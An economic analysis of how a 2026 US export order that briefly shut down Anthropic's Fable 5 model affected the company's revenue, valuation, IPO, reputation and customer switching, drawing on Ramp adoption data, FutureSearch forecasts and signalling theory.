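The safeguard that Anthropic added to bring Fable 5 back sends some harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. If that happened to 5% of Fable 5's use, and Anthropic charged the Opus price for those requests, it would have lost about $50 million in revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic may lose more from programmers who stop paying for Fable 5 because their requests keep going to an older model.

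Giving the government early access to future models could be more expensive. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 for 13 days at the government's request. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so by the same method, each day without a model like Fable 5 would now cost the company about $13 million. A 13-day delay to a similar launch would cost about $170 million, as much as the June shutdown.

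The computing power that Anthropic promised for government tests is a further cost of unknown size.

### Customers who leave for good

One per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $170 million, slightly more than the central estimate of its losses from the June shutdown. If the order drove away customers who accounted for 1% of revenue, Anthropic would lose about as much every quarter as it did in the whole shutdown, and the loss would rise as those customers' spending grew.

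There is no sign that customers are leaving in large numbers. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose slightly in July, according to Ramp. But a business is included in that share even if it has moved most of its work elsewhere. For example, a bank that used to send Claude all its coding work and now splits it between two developers would still be included, even though Anthropic's income from it might have halved.

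Foreign customers had more reason to leave than American ones, because the order targeted them. Ramp's data covers only businesses in the United States, so it omits foreign customers, who may be the most important group.

### Revenue before and after the order

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The shutdown fell almost entirely in the second quarter, so the sales lost during it slightly inflated third-quarter growth. Adding back $164 million in lost sales would raise second-quarter growth to about 147% and lower third-quarter growth to about 44.5%.

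The annualised figures suggest that the order did not cause much of the slowdown, unless its delayed effects were large. Annualised revenue rose by 38% between May and July, a period that included the whole shutdown. Third-quarter revenue corresponds to about $68 billion a year, only about 5% above the July figure. Growth therefore seems to have slowed mainly later in the summer, when Fable 5 was already back. However, the July figure came from an unnamed source, and The Next Web advised readers to treat it as a rough guide. Customers who decided to leave in June might also have needed months to move their work.

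Anthropic's annualised revenue is a poor guide to the effect of a short ban. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, citing a person familiar with the matter, explains that the company multiplies its last 28 days of pay-by-use sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income (quoted in Willison, 2026). All 18 days of the order could fall within one 28-day window. A one-off loss of $132 million in pay-by-use sales would then reduce annualised revenue by $1.7 billion, and the whole reduction would disappear four weeks after the model returned. Annualised revenue could therefore fall sharply in June and then rebound strongly even if no customer left.

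Several other things slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue compared with the second quarter, nearly four times the central estimate for the shutdown. Nolan thought competitors' lower prices might be the reason. Anthropic may have offered some of the discounts to reassure customers after the order, but there is no public evidence of this. GPT-5.6 went on general sale nine days into the quarter at about half the price of Fable 5. The original data-retention rule also lasted until September.

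Anthropic's spending on short-term compute suggests strong demand, because a company with too few customers would have little reason to rent expensive extra chips, although some of the chips may have been used for training and research. The order had very little to do with the rise in total operating expenses from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, or with the fall in the adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15%. The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and the charge for the donation programme.

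The net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter has even less to do with export controls. Most of it was an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic's convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares, had become more valuable as investors came to think the company was worth more.

### Sales that Anthropic gives up by choice

Anthropic refuses some sales that the law allows. It does not sell to Chinese-owned companies, and in April it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. It also turned away customers who could not accept the 30-day data rule.

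Anthropic would lose almost nothing if the Commerce Department prohibited sales of Claude to Chinese-owned companies, but it would lose customers if the ban applied to French or Japanese companies.

A government rule could still be stricter than Anthropic's own. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) examines how the company described this risk in its prospectus. Anthropic warned that future American rules could stop it from serving customers with links to China and require new technical checks on users. A rule based on links could cover many more companies than one based on ownership, such as a German carmaker with a Chinese joint venture. Anthropic also warned that China might respond by restricting access to American models and platforms.

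Voluntary limits may also have benefits that an order does not, because the developer can choose the date, explain the reason and warn customers in time for them to prepare. Anthropic's customers got no such warning in June.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe their main business risks in a prospectus. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks. The company told investors about the June order and warned that similar actions could happen again.

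Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, links that sentence to events in February, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The sentence is therefore not evidence that the June order caused material losses.

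The February dispute began because Anthropic would not let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, but in September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned investors that, whatever the result, the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or to demand extra protection in their contracts. An export order could plausibly have the same effects, but measuring them would require separating them from the effects of the February dispute, which involved the same government in the same year.

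Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies routinely warn that policy changes could affect them, particularly if they sell to the government. Lawyers include such warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits if its shares fall, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely a loss is. But Anthropic, unlike most companies, could cite a recent case in which the government shut down its best product in an afternoon, so investors had reason to take its warning more seriously.

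### How an order can affect a company's value

A company's value depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so the money lost during a brief interruption matters much less than how the interruption changes those expectations. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion before the order. A loss of $164 million is less than 0.02% of that.

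A developer might care more about the precedent than about a few weeks of lost revenue, because the risk of another order could matter far more to the company's value. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the events of June persuaded investors that there was an extra 2% chance of a permanent control that would halve Anthropic's value. That belief would reduce the company's value by 1%, or nearly $10 billion, about 60 times the sales lost in the shutdown.

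An order can also raise investors' expectations for the company, for instance by convincing them that the government considers the model exceptionally powerful. The risk of future bans lowers the company's value, but that loss is only part of the order's total effect.

### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch tried to measure this change directly in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). It compared its forecasts from before the order with new ones made on 18 June, then updated two of them after Commerce lifted the controls. Each forecast has a median and an 80% range, with a 10% chance of a result below the range and a 10% chance of one above it.

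| Forecast | Before the order | During the order | After Commerce lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value 90 days after listing, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Market value, low end of range | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Listing date, median | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Listing date, late end of range | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |

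The order hardly changed FutureSearch's median forecasts, but it made the bad outcomes worse. FutureSearch still expected Anthropic's annualised revenue to be about $93 billion in May 2027. It slightly raised its forecast for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which ran on models that the order did not cover. The median forecast for Anthropic's market value rose because SpaceX had just listed at a very high price, which suggested that investors would pay more for other giant technology companies.

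The low end changed mainly because of how shares reach the market. Anthropic would have had to disclose an active order against its best model as a major risk, and questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews prospectuses, could have pushed the share sale into 2027. FutureSearch also raised its probability of a long conflict, with the government keeping Anthropic's most expensive models under control, from 10% to 22%. In the worst cases, Anthropic could lose its most expensive product for good. FutureSearch gave a 15% chance that by May 2027 the best generally available model would again cost $25 per million output tokens, the Opus price, instead of $50.

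FutureSearch estimated that half to three quarters of the damage at the low end disappeared when Commerce lifted the order. It did not expect a full recovery because investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best model. This account of how a short ban affects a company seems sensible, but it comes from one forecaster's model. A comparison over a few days can also pick up unrelated news, as the SpaceX listing shows.

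FutureSearch overestimated how long the shutdown would last. On 18 June, its median forecast for Fable 5's return was 22 July, three weeks after the actual date. Some of the extra risk in its June forecasts therefore came from expecting a longer dispute than the one that took place.

### The November share listing

Ordinary business news also affected expectations of Anthropic's value before it listed. According to Mowshowitz, prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% when the slower third-quarter growth became known. For a company worth about $1 trillion, that is about $40 billion. Mowshowitz thought the fall was small because traders already knew that Anthropic's models had been through a weak period against competitors.

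Anthropic priced its IPO on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's June median forecast. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that it sold shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the base offering. The shares rose 17% on 19 November, the first day of trading, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. That implies a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, some 55% more than before the order.

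Much of that increase came from Anthropic's growth, so it is fairer to compare the company's value with its sales. Before the order, investors valued Anthropic at about 20.5 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion. At the offer price, it was worth about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Investors were paying slightly more for each dollar of sales than before the government showed that it could switch off the company's best model.

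This is good evidence against the more alarming predictions from June, when the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune that Anthropic was hurting itself most by fighting the federal government, and could damage its future valuation and share price. If the order caused such damage, other good news outweighed it. But the comparison does not rule out damage, because market sentiment had also changed, and investors might have paid 23 or 24 times sales without the order.

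The share price has since moved too much for anyone to detect a small effect. Terrats (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that the shares fell below $83 within a week of listing. By 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. That is above the top of FutureSearch's June forecast range, although the forecast is for February 2027. Between the week after listing and 4 December, Anthropic's value rose by more than $600 billion, thousands of times the sales it probably lost in the shutdown.

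## How a restriction can raise reputation and demand

A ban can also bring a developer customers by persuading people that the model is unusually good or simply by making them want it more. Within days of the June order, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, predicted that it would "probably boost" Anthropic. In TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest feud with the Trump admin may actually help it*, Kharazian said there is "a lot of aura" in having a model named as too dangerous to use. Ramp's later figures do not support the prediction. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic kept rising after the order, but more slowly than before.

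### What a ban tells buyers about a model

Sellers usually know more about the quality of a complicated product than buyers do. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how someone with a hidden quality can prove it by doing something that is harder for people who lack it. An employer can't see how able an applicant is. But if studying is easier for able people, they will take a degree and others will decide it isn't worth the effort. The employer can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

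Any developer can advertise its model as the best, so buyers learn little from the claim. (Buyers can learn something from heavy spending on advertising, as the economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974, because a company recovers the money only if customers like the product enough to buy it again.) The officials who impose a ban have no interest in selling the model and may know things about it that buyers don't.

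How much buyers should learn from a ban depends on how much likelier officials are to ban an exceptional model than an ordinary one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer sees a 30% chance that a new model is far ahead of its rivals, and thinks officials would ban 20% of such models but only 5% of ordinary frontier models. After a ban, the chance that the model is far ahead becomes:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 63%

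If officials dislike the developer and would ban 20% of its models whatever their quality, the chance stays at 30%. So the June order gave customers who saw it as political punishment little reason to think better of Fable 5. The signal also weakens when officials restrict every developer. Two weeks after the order, they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 as well, which helped OpenAI's reputation as much as the order had helped Anthropic's.

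Signals matter most when buyers can't check quality themselves. A software company can compare two models on its 50 hardest bugs in an afternoon, and then it doesn't have to rely on Lutnick's opinion. Nobody could run that test on Fable 5 during the 18-day ban, so poor results couldn't damage its reputation.

A developer's own refusal to sell a model is weak evidence of the model's quality. Withholding a mediocre model costs less than withholding an excellent one, because fewer people would have bought it, so a developer with a mediocre model loses little by bluffing. Spence's argument requires the opposite, that the signal cost less when the product is better. Refusal becomes good evidence only when something else would expose a bluff, such as outsiders testing the model or the developer later selling it.

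### Wanting what is hard to get

Scarcity can raise demand even when buyers learn nothing about quality. In 1968, the psychologist Timothy Brock proposed commodity theory, which holds that people value a useful thing more when it is harder to obtain. Jack Brehm's *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) had proposed a related idea, that people want to do something more after they lose the freedom to do it.

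In the best-known experiment, Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole (1975) asked students to rate a cookie from a jar. Students found it more desirable when the jar held two cookies than when it held ten, and more desirable still when the experimenter replaced a full jar with a nearly empty one. But Robert Cialdini points out in *Influence* that they did not think the scarce cookies tasted better.

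A closer parallel to the June order is Miami's ban in the early 1970s on detergents containing phosphates, which polluted water. Michael Mazis and colleagues compared shoppers there with shoppers in Tampa, where the same products were still on sale, and found that the Miami shoppers rated phosphate detergents as more effective than the Tampa shoppers did. Officials had not praised how well phosphates clean, so the higher ratings look like an effect of scarcity rather than signalling.

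The effect would probably be weaker for a model like Fable 5. Most customers had barely tried it in three days, so they lost little they were used to. A bank's purchasing department has to justify its spending, unlike a person choosing a cookie. Close substitutes were also on sale, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8. And most of the experiments measure ratings, not purchases.

A developer also can't sell a banned model to the people who now want it, so it gains only if they buy one of its other models or are still interested when the ban ends. Scarcity should stop helping soon after that, since anyone can then buy the model. A reputation for quality could last longer if the model lives up to it.

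### GPT-2

OpenAI made the first famous attempt to withhold a language model, GPT-2, in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a piece of writing for several plausible paragraphs, which was remarkable at the time. OpenAI published a small version but kept back the full one, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news and spam. News outlets went further, describing the model in headlines as "too dangerous to release".

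Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they couldn't check its claims. The company released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had trained and published a model of similar size, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

GPT-2 brought OpenAI a lot of attention, but it provides no evidence about sales because OpenAI had no commercial product until the following year. Its staged release probably made later warnings less believable. OpenAI had described that release as a way to find out whether the model would be misused, so the lack of misuse doesn't show that the warning was insincere. But anyone who remembered 2019 had a reason to be sceptical in April 2026, particularly as Anthropic's Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's research director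 and one of GPT-2's creators.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to defenders through Project Glasswing, whose partners included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use, about 2% of its first-quarter revenue, after which they would have to pay.

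Many people thought that "too dangerous to release" was marketing. TechCrunch wrote that Anthropic had itself "marketed" the model as dangerous. The announcement suited Anthropic commercially. The company was preparing to sell shares, the announcement gave investors reason to think it had something its rivals lacked, and the partners were some of the largest possible customers. Two months later, Anthropic was selling Fable 5, the same class of model with safeguards, to the public.

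But Anthropic supported its announcement with evidence that a bluffing company could not have produced. It published details of flaws that Mythos Preview had found and developers had since fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outside experts were also worried. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, who later organised the open letter against the June order, warned of a time when every ransomware gang could find and exploit flaws at minimal cost. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said that AI had "crossed a threshold" in the threat to critical infrastructure. His warning is weaker evidence than Stamos's because Cisco was a Glasswing partner and sells security products.

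Limited computing capacity may have been one reason for the narrow release, along with the danger. In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), published the following month, Kharazian wrote that Claude's users had recently faced frequent outages and usage limits. Offering everyone a larger and more expensive model would have made these problems worse. Limited capacity also makes the refusal a weaker signal, because a company that lacks the chips to serve more customers gives up little by turning them away.

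The danger seems to have been real, and Anthropic benefited from talking about it, but neither point establishes its motive. It is even less clear whether the announcement brought in customers. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses rose by 3.8 percentage points in April, compared with 6.3 points in March, but the outages could account for the slower growth.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

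Kharazian based the June prediction on Anthropic's earlier fight with the government. Kharazian told TechCrunch that the month in which the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk was "Anthropic's best month on record" for business adoption.

That dispute was over contract terms. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, putting a $200 million Pentagon contract at risk. The government responded on 27 February and 3 March with the designation, the order to federal agencies, and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military,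 according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

If the episode sent customers a signal, it was about Anthropic's values rather than Claude's capabilities. The signal was credible because a company that didn't care about mass surveillance or autonomous weapons would probably not have given up $200 million to pretend that it did. Customers who shared those concerns, or who wanted a supplier that sticks to its terms, had a reason to prefer Claude. This appeal differs from the "aura" of a dangerous model, so even a clear boost in March would be weak support for the prediction about June.

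On 28 February, the day after President Trump's order to federal agencies, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's American App Store. OpenAI had just announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and some consumers switched to Claude in protest. But free downloads bring in no money themselves, and Claude had already been climbing the chart for weeks, helped by Super Bowl advertisements that made fun of advertising in ChatGPT.

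Card payments are better evidence because they count people who pay. Indagari, which analyses the spending of about 28 million American consumers, found that Claude gained paying subscribers at a record rate between January and February. The designation came with only a day of February left, so it can't explain most of that growth, although the dispute had been in the news before then.

Ramp's figures for businesses show the same pattern. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reported that the share of its business customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.7% to 19.5% in January. It reached 24.4% in February and 30.6% in March. February, almost all of which came before the designation, was the best month on record until March surpassed it. The number of paying businesses grew by about 25% in each of those two months. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*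 (2026) reported that Anthropic was already winning about 70% of its head-to-head contests with OpenAI by February.

The March figures are good evidence that the designation would not ruin Anthropic. In Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, Kharazian concluded from them that businesses had "shrugged it off". That is a fair reading, and more modest than the later claim of a boost.

In March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures, saying they could "cripple Anthropic", according to AP's *Federal judge temporarily blocks the Pentagon*. Businesses that knew of the ruling had less to fear from buying Claude, so Anthropic's growth in March doesn't show how it would have fared under a fully enforced ban.

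Two later rulings had different outcomes, but they dealt with separate designations under different laws. MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026) reported that on 27 August Lin found the government's actions "illegal and baseless" and held that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. MeriTalk noted that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The appeals court's September decision upheld only the other designation, which the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that this decision supports limits on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Contractors are therefore much freer to use Claude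 for other work, such as their own accounting, than they were under the original ban.

Relations with the rest of the government had improved by then. Lutnick signalled in early September that Anthropic was back in the president's favour, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026).

### Did the June order boost Anthropic?

Ramp counts a business as an Anthropic customer in any month it paid the company. The figures from May onward use a different method from those through April, so the two sets don't form a continuous series.

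| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change in percentage points | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | +4.9 | About 35% |
| March | 30.6% | +6.3 | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% |
| May (new method) | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% |
| August (revised) | 43.5% | +0.3 before revision | 39.5% |
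| September | 43.8% | +0.2 | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% |

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) put the real rise in May at 2.5 points. The rest of the 6.6-point increase, from 34.4% in April to 41% in May, came from a change of method that better tracked what businesses spend, so comparing the two figures overstates the growth just before the order.

Anthropic gained 1.4 points in June, the month of the order, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). This was its smallest monthly gain of the year up to that point, and growth slowed further in July. From May to October, Anthropic gained 3.8 points in total, as much as in April alone.

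Anthropic's growth was already slowing before the order, so the slowdown doesn't show that the order did harm. The gain in April was about 60% of the gain in March, and the gain in May was about 66% of the gain in April. If growth had kept slowing at roughly that pace, Anthropic would have gained about 1.6 points in June, but it gained 1.4. The difference of 0.2 points is around 140 businesses in a sample of 70,000 and is smaller than Ramp's later correction to a single month, so the June figure shows no visible boost or damage from the order.

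Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) first put Anthropic's adoption rate at 43.8% for August. Ramp has since lowered that to 43.5%, its original figure for July. If the July figure still stands, Anthropic gained nothing in August. Revisions usually change the adoption figures by only a few tenths of a point, but they can change Ramp's spending figures much more as late transactions come in. Ramp first reported that the heaviest spenders had cut their AI budgets by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee, but it later raised the August figure to $8,568, which turned the fall into a rise.

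Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI gives the prediction better support. Anthropic's lead grew from 1.5 points in May to 2.9 in June and 4.2 in October, so the order didn't stop it from pulling ahead. But the lead was growing faster before the order, by about 2.6 points in May compared with about 1.4 in June. OpenAI is also an imperfect comparison, because the government delayed OpenAI's new model in the same month.

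### Growth after a ban and growth because of it

Anthropic was growing extremely fast before any ban. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026, according to company figures cited by the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026). When a company is growing that fast, growth will follow almost any event, so growth after a ban does not show that the ban caused it.

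Anthropic's share of spending can change a lot for reasons unrelated to a ban. In Ramp's token data, which come from a smaller group of businesses, its share rose from 51.3% in the last full week of September to 60.5% four weeks later, although no ban was in force. If the same rise had followed the June order, many people would have taken it as proof that the order increased demand.

Anthropic could run a much better test than a comparison of monthly totals. It could compare daily sign-ups just before and after 12 June, ask new business customers how they had heard of Claude, and check whether sign-ups rose most where the ban had the most press coverage. If scarcity raised demand, interest should have been highest while Fable 5 was unavailable and faded soon after 1 July. A better reputation for quality should have brought in customers who stayed and bought the strongest model. The weak uptake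 of Fable 5 in July gives little support to that, though its high price could have hidden such an effect.

### What Ramp's sample leaves out

Ramp's customers are not typical. More than half of them were paying for AI in March, whereas a nationally representative survey described in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that only 17% to 20% of American businesses were using it between December and May. Part of the gap arises because Ramp looks for a payment during a month, while the Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*. But Ramp (2025) has accepted as fair the criticism that its customers may be more ready than others to adopt AI. People who follow AI closely are also the most likely to have heard of the ban and to be impressed by it, so if a boost existed anywhere, it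 should have shown up in this sample.

The index also does not measure the use of free tools or AI features inside other software, or how heavily a business uses what it buys, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) explains. In a March survey by the research company IDC, reported by The Changelog (2026), only 19% of more than 1,000 organisations used Claude extensively, a smaller share than for OpenAI's or Google's products.

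This matters for revenue because 1% of businesses provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). In May, the top 1% of firms spent a median of $7,449 per employee on AI, compared with $11.38 at the typical firm. At those rates, one heavy spender brings in as much revenue as about 650 typical firms with the same number of employees. The June gain of 1.4 points was roughly 1,000 extra businesses on Ramp's platform. Losing two heavy spenders could have reduced revenue by more than those 1,000 businesses added, even though the adoption figure rose.

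The sample also leaves out the groups with the most reason to think worse of Anthropic, including federal agencies, which the February measures affected most directly, and foreign customers. The ban might have excited a start-up in Austin, but a hospital in Lyon was more likely to conclude that it couldn't count on an American supplier.

### Did Anthropic's warnings invite the order?

A reputation for building dangerous models impresses officials as well as customers. The Financial Times measured how often the leading developers and their chief executives mentioned risk, regulation or restrictions in official statements, social media posts and articles in 2026. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), which republished the analysis, reports that five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned these topics, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI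 and Sam Altman. Critics said that after months of warnings, particularly about Mythos, Anthropic should not have been surprised when the government believed them.

Others blamed Anthropic's handling of the White House. Lawfare published an argument that the company kept making an enemy of the administration for no good reason. The journalist Ingram, drawing on former White House adviser Dean Ball, suggested that Anthropic had been naive or foolhardy to release Mythos so soon after the Pentagon dispute. Evans found it funny that people who had spent years asking for restrictions objected when they came. That is a little unfair, because the restrictions came in a letter with a deadline, rather than the law with published standards that Anthropic had asked for.

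The word count can't show that the warnings caused the order. Some of the words probably came from the dispute with the Pentagon, because a company fighting government restrictions in court has to talk about them. OpenAI also fits the theory poorly, because it talked about these subjects an eighth as often and officials still held back its next model within two weeks.

However, OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order that shut off a product already on sale. Anthropic's warnings may help explain the difference, because they made a small finding look like the start of something worse. When Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, officials already had Anthropic's statement that the model could cause serious damage without them, so it would have been hard to wait until Monday to act. But if Anthropic had stayed quiet, the banks and software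 companies that used its early warning to repair their systems would have been worse off, and officials would presumably have learned what Mythos could do from their own tests anyway.

The order also forced Anthropic to make an argument that could weaken its own reputation. To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic told the public that rivals' models could do what Amazon's report described. The claim was about one narrow bypass, not everything Fable 5 could do, but a customer deciding whether to pay twice the price of a rival's model could easily have taken it as a reason not to.

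## Where customers go when a model is restricted

When the June order made Fable 5 unavailable, its customers could move to an older Claude model, buy from another American developer, run a foreign or open-weight model, or wait. Most businesses probably stayed with Claude. OpenAI had a strong summer, but much more because of a good, cheap new model than because of the order. Politicians abroad called for less dependence on American AI. Canada has since committed money to that goal, although it still relies on American chips and some American data-centre companies.

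### Choosing a replacement

If Fable 5 were restricted, an insurer that uses it to check claims for errors could switch to Opus 4.8 within minutes by changing the model's name in its software. The contract would stay the same and the price would halve, though the new model might make more mistakes. Moving to OpenAI would take longer if the insurer weren't already a customer. Its lawyers would have to read new terms, its security team would have to approve a new place for customer data, and its engineers would have to retest instructions they wrote for Claude. *Total Recall*, from the research firm Forrester, points out that models behave differently enough for rerouting to require new engineering and design work.

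Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how long the customer expects the ban to last. Suppose, with invented figures, that switching costs the insurer $40,000 and that the rival's model is worth $5,000 a week more to it than Opus 4.8. The insurer gains by switching only if the ban lasts longer than eight weeks. The actual ban lasted less than three weeks, although FutureSearch's median forecast on 18 June implied almost six. A long ban therefore does more damage per week than a short one, because more customers find it worth paying to switch and, having paid, have little reason to return quickly.

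Contracts keep some customers from leaving. A business that has committed to spending a fixed sum with Anthropic is better off using it on Opus 4.8 than paying OpenAI as well. But most customers pay by use and can leave at short notice.

Many of Anthropic's business customers already had an account with OpenAI. In January, 79% of them also paid OpenAI, according to Ramp. This was still common in October, when Kharazian reports that 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, or about 64% of those that paid Anthropic. Having both accounts makes switching easier, but if a company's engineers use Claude and its sales team uses ChatGPT, neither team has tested the other's model on its own work.

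Some businesses use software that can call several suppliers. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests to models from dozens of laboratories through a single interface, so changing supplier mostly means changing the model's name. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) counts 131 companies that run models for its users, often several for the same model. Having several companies run a model protects customers if one has an outage, but not if a government bans the model itself, because every company then has to stop offering it.

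Forrester thought the June order had probably done little harm to business teams, because most had only tested Fable 5 in its three days on sale and had not built it into their products. Ramp's figures for July, after the model returned, fit that view. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of business spending on Anthropic's models and Fable 5 for 11.4%, according to Willison. A ban on Opus 4.8 would have been much more disruptive, because thousands of companies had working software that depended on it.

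Some customers would have left in June anyway. In January, about 4% of each company's business customers cancelled. At that rate, Anthropic would lose about 2.4% of its business customers in any 18 days, so counting every customer who left during the shutdown would overstate the effect of the order.

### Restricting one developer or all of them

A ban on one developer helps its rivals only if they have something comparable to sell. In June, Fable 5's rivals probably had nothing on general sale to match it. GPT-5.6 might have been a substitute for the last five days of the shutdown, but OpenAI could not sell it to everyone until eight days after Fable 5 returned, because of the government's request.

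If officials hold back every American developer's newest models, customers have nothing better to switch to and mostly stay where they are. This protects established companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which can keep earning money from their older models, while a newcomer may have no older model that anyone wants. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised its share of Ramp's businesses from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian expects it to put pressure on both leaders' prices. A general freeze on new models would make such a gain much harder.

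The protection would wear off as models outside the government's reach caught up. Open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, so after a much longer freeze, American companies would be trying to sell models no better than the ones customers could download.

Foreign customers risk losing more than American ones. If a ban stops every American developer from offering its newest models to foreign users, a hospital in Lyon has to choose between older American models and European or Chinese ones, while hospitals in Ohio are unaffected. Even a ban on one company can make the Lyon hospital wary of other American developers. It could replace Claude with GPT-5.6, but the officials who sent Anthropic its order could send OpenAI one next. An order against one American developer can therefore cost its American rivals some foreign sales, which partly offsets what they gain at home.

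### OpenAI's growth after GPT-5.6

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% to more than $40 billion in the first part of the third quarter, according to the Financial Times report *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*. People familiar with the company credited the July launch of GPT-5.6, which followed a sluggish start to the year. Rike and Buchanan (2026) reported in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that OpenAI's revenue for the whole quarter was $10 billion, and that the company said more than half came from businesses.

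Very little of this growth can be business that the order took from Anthropic. A 35% rise to $40 billion adds about $10 billion a year. The central estimate of Anthropic's losses assumes that customers took a quarter of their Fable 5 use elsewhere or put it off, which comes to about $65 million over the 18 days, or $1.3 billion a year. Even if all of that had gone to OpenAI and stayed there, it would explain only about an eighth of the increase. The timing doesn't fit either, because customers who switched during the shutdown did so in June, before the quarter in which OpenAI's revenue jumped.

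The share of businesses paying OpenAI barely changed between May and July, so Ramp's customer counts don't show a rush to OpenAI either. OpenAI's new revenue probably came mostly from existing customers, or from consumers and large companies that Ramp's data mostly miss. The Financial Times attributed a dip in Anthropic's growth in June largely to the order, but it also found that growth had since rebounded, as one would expect if most customers had waited or used another Claude model.

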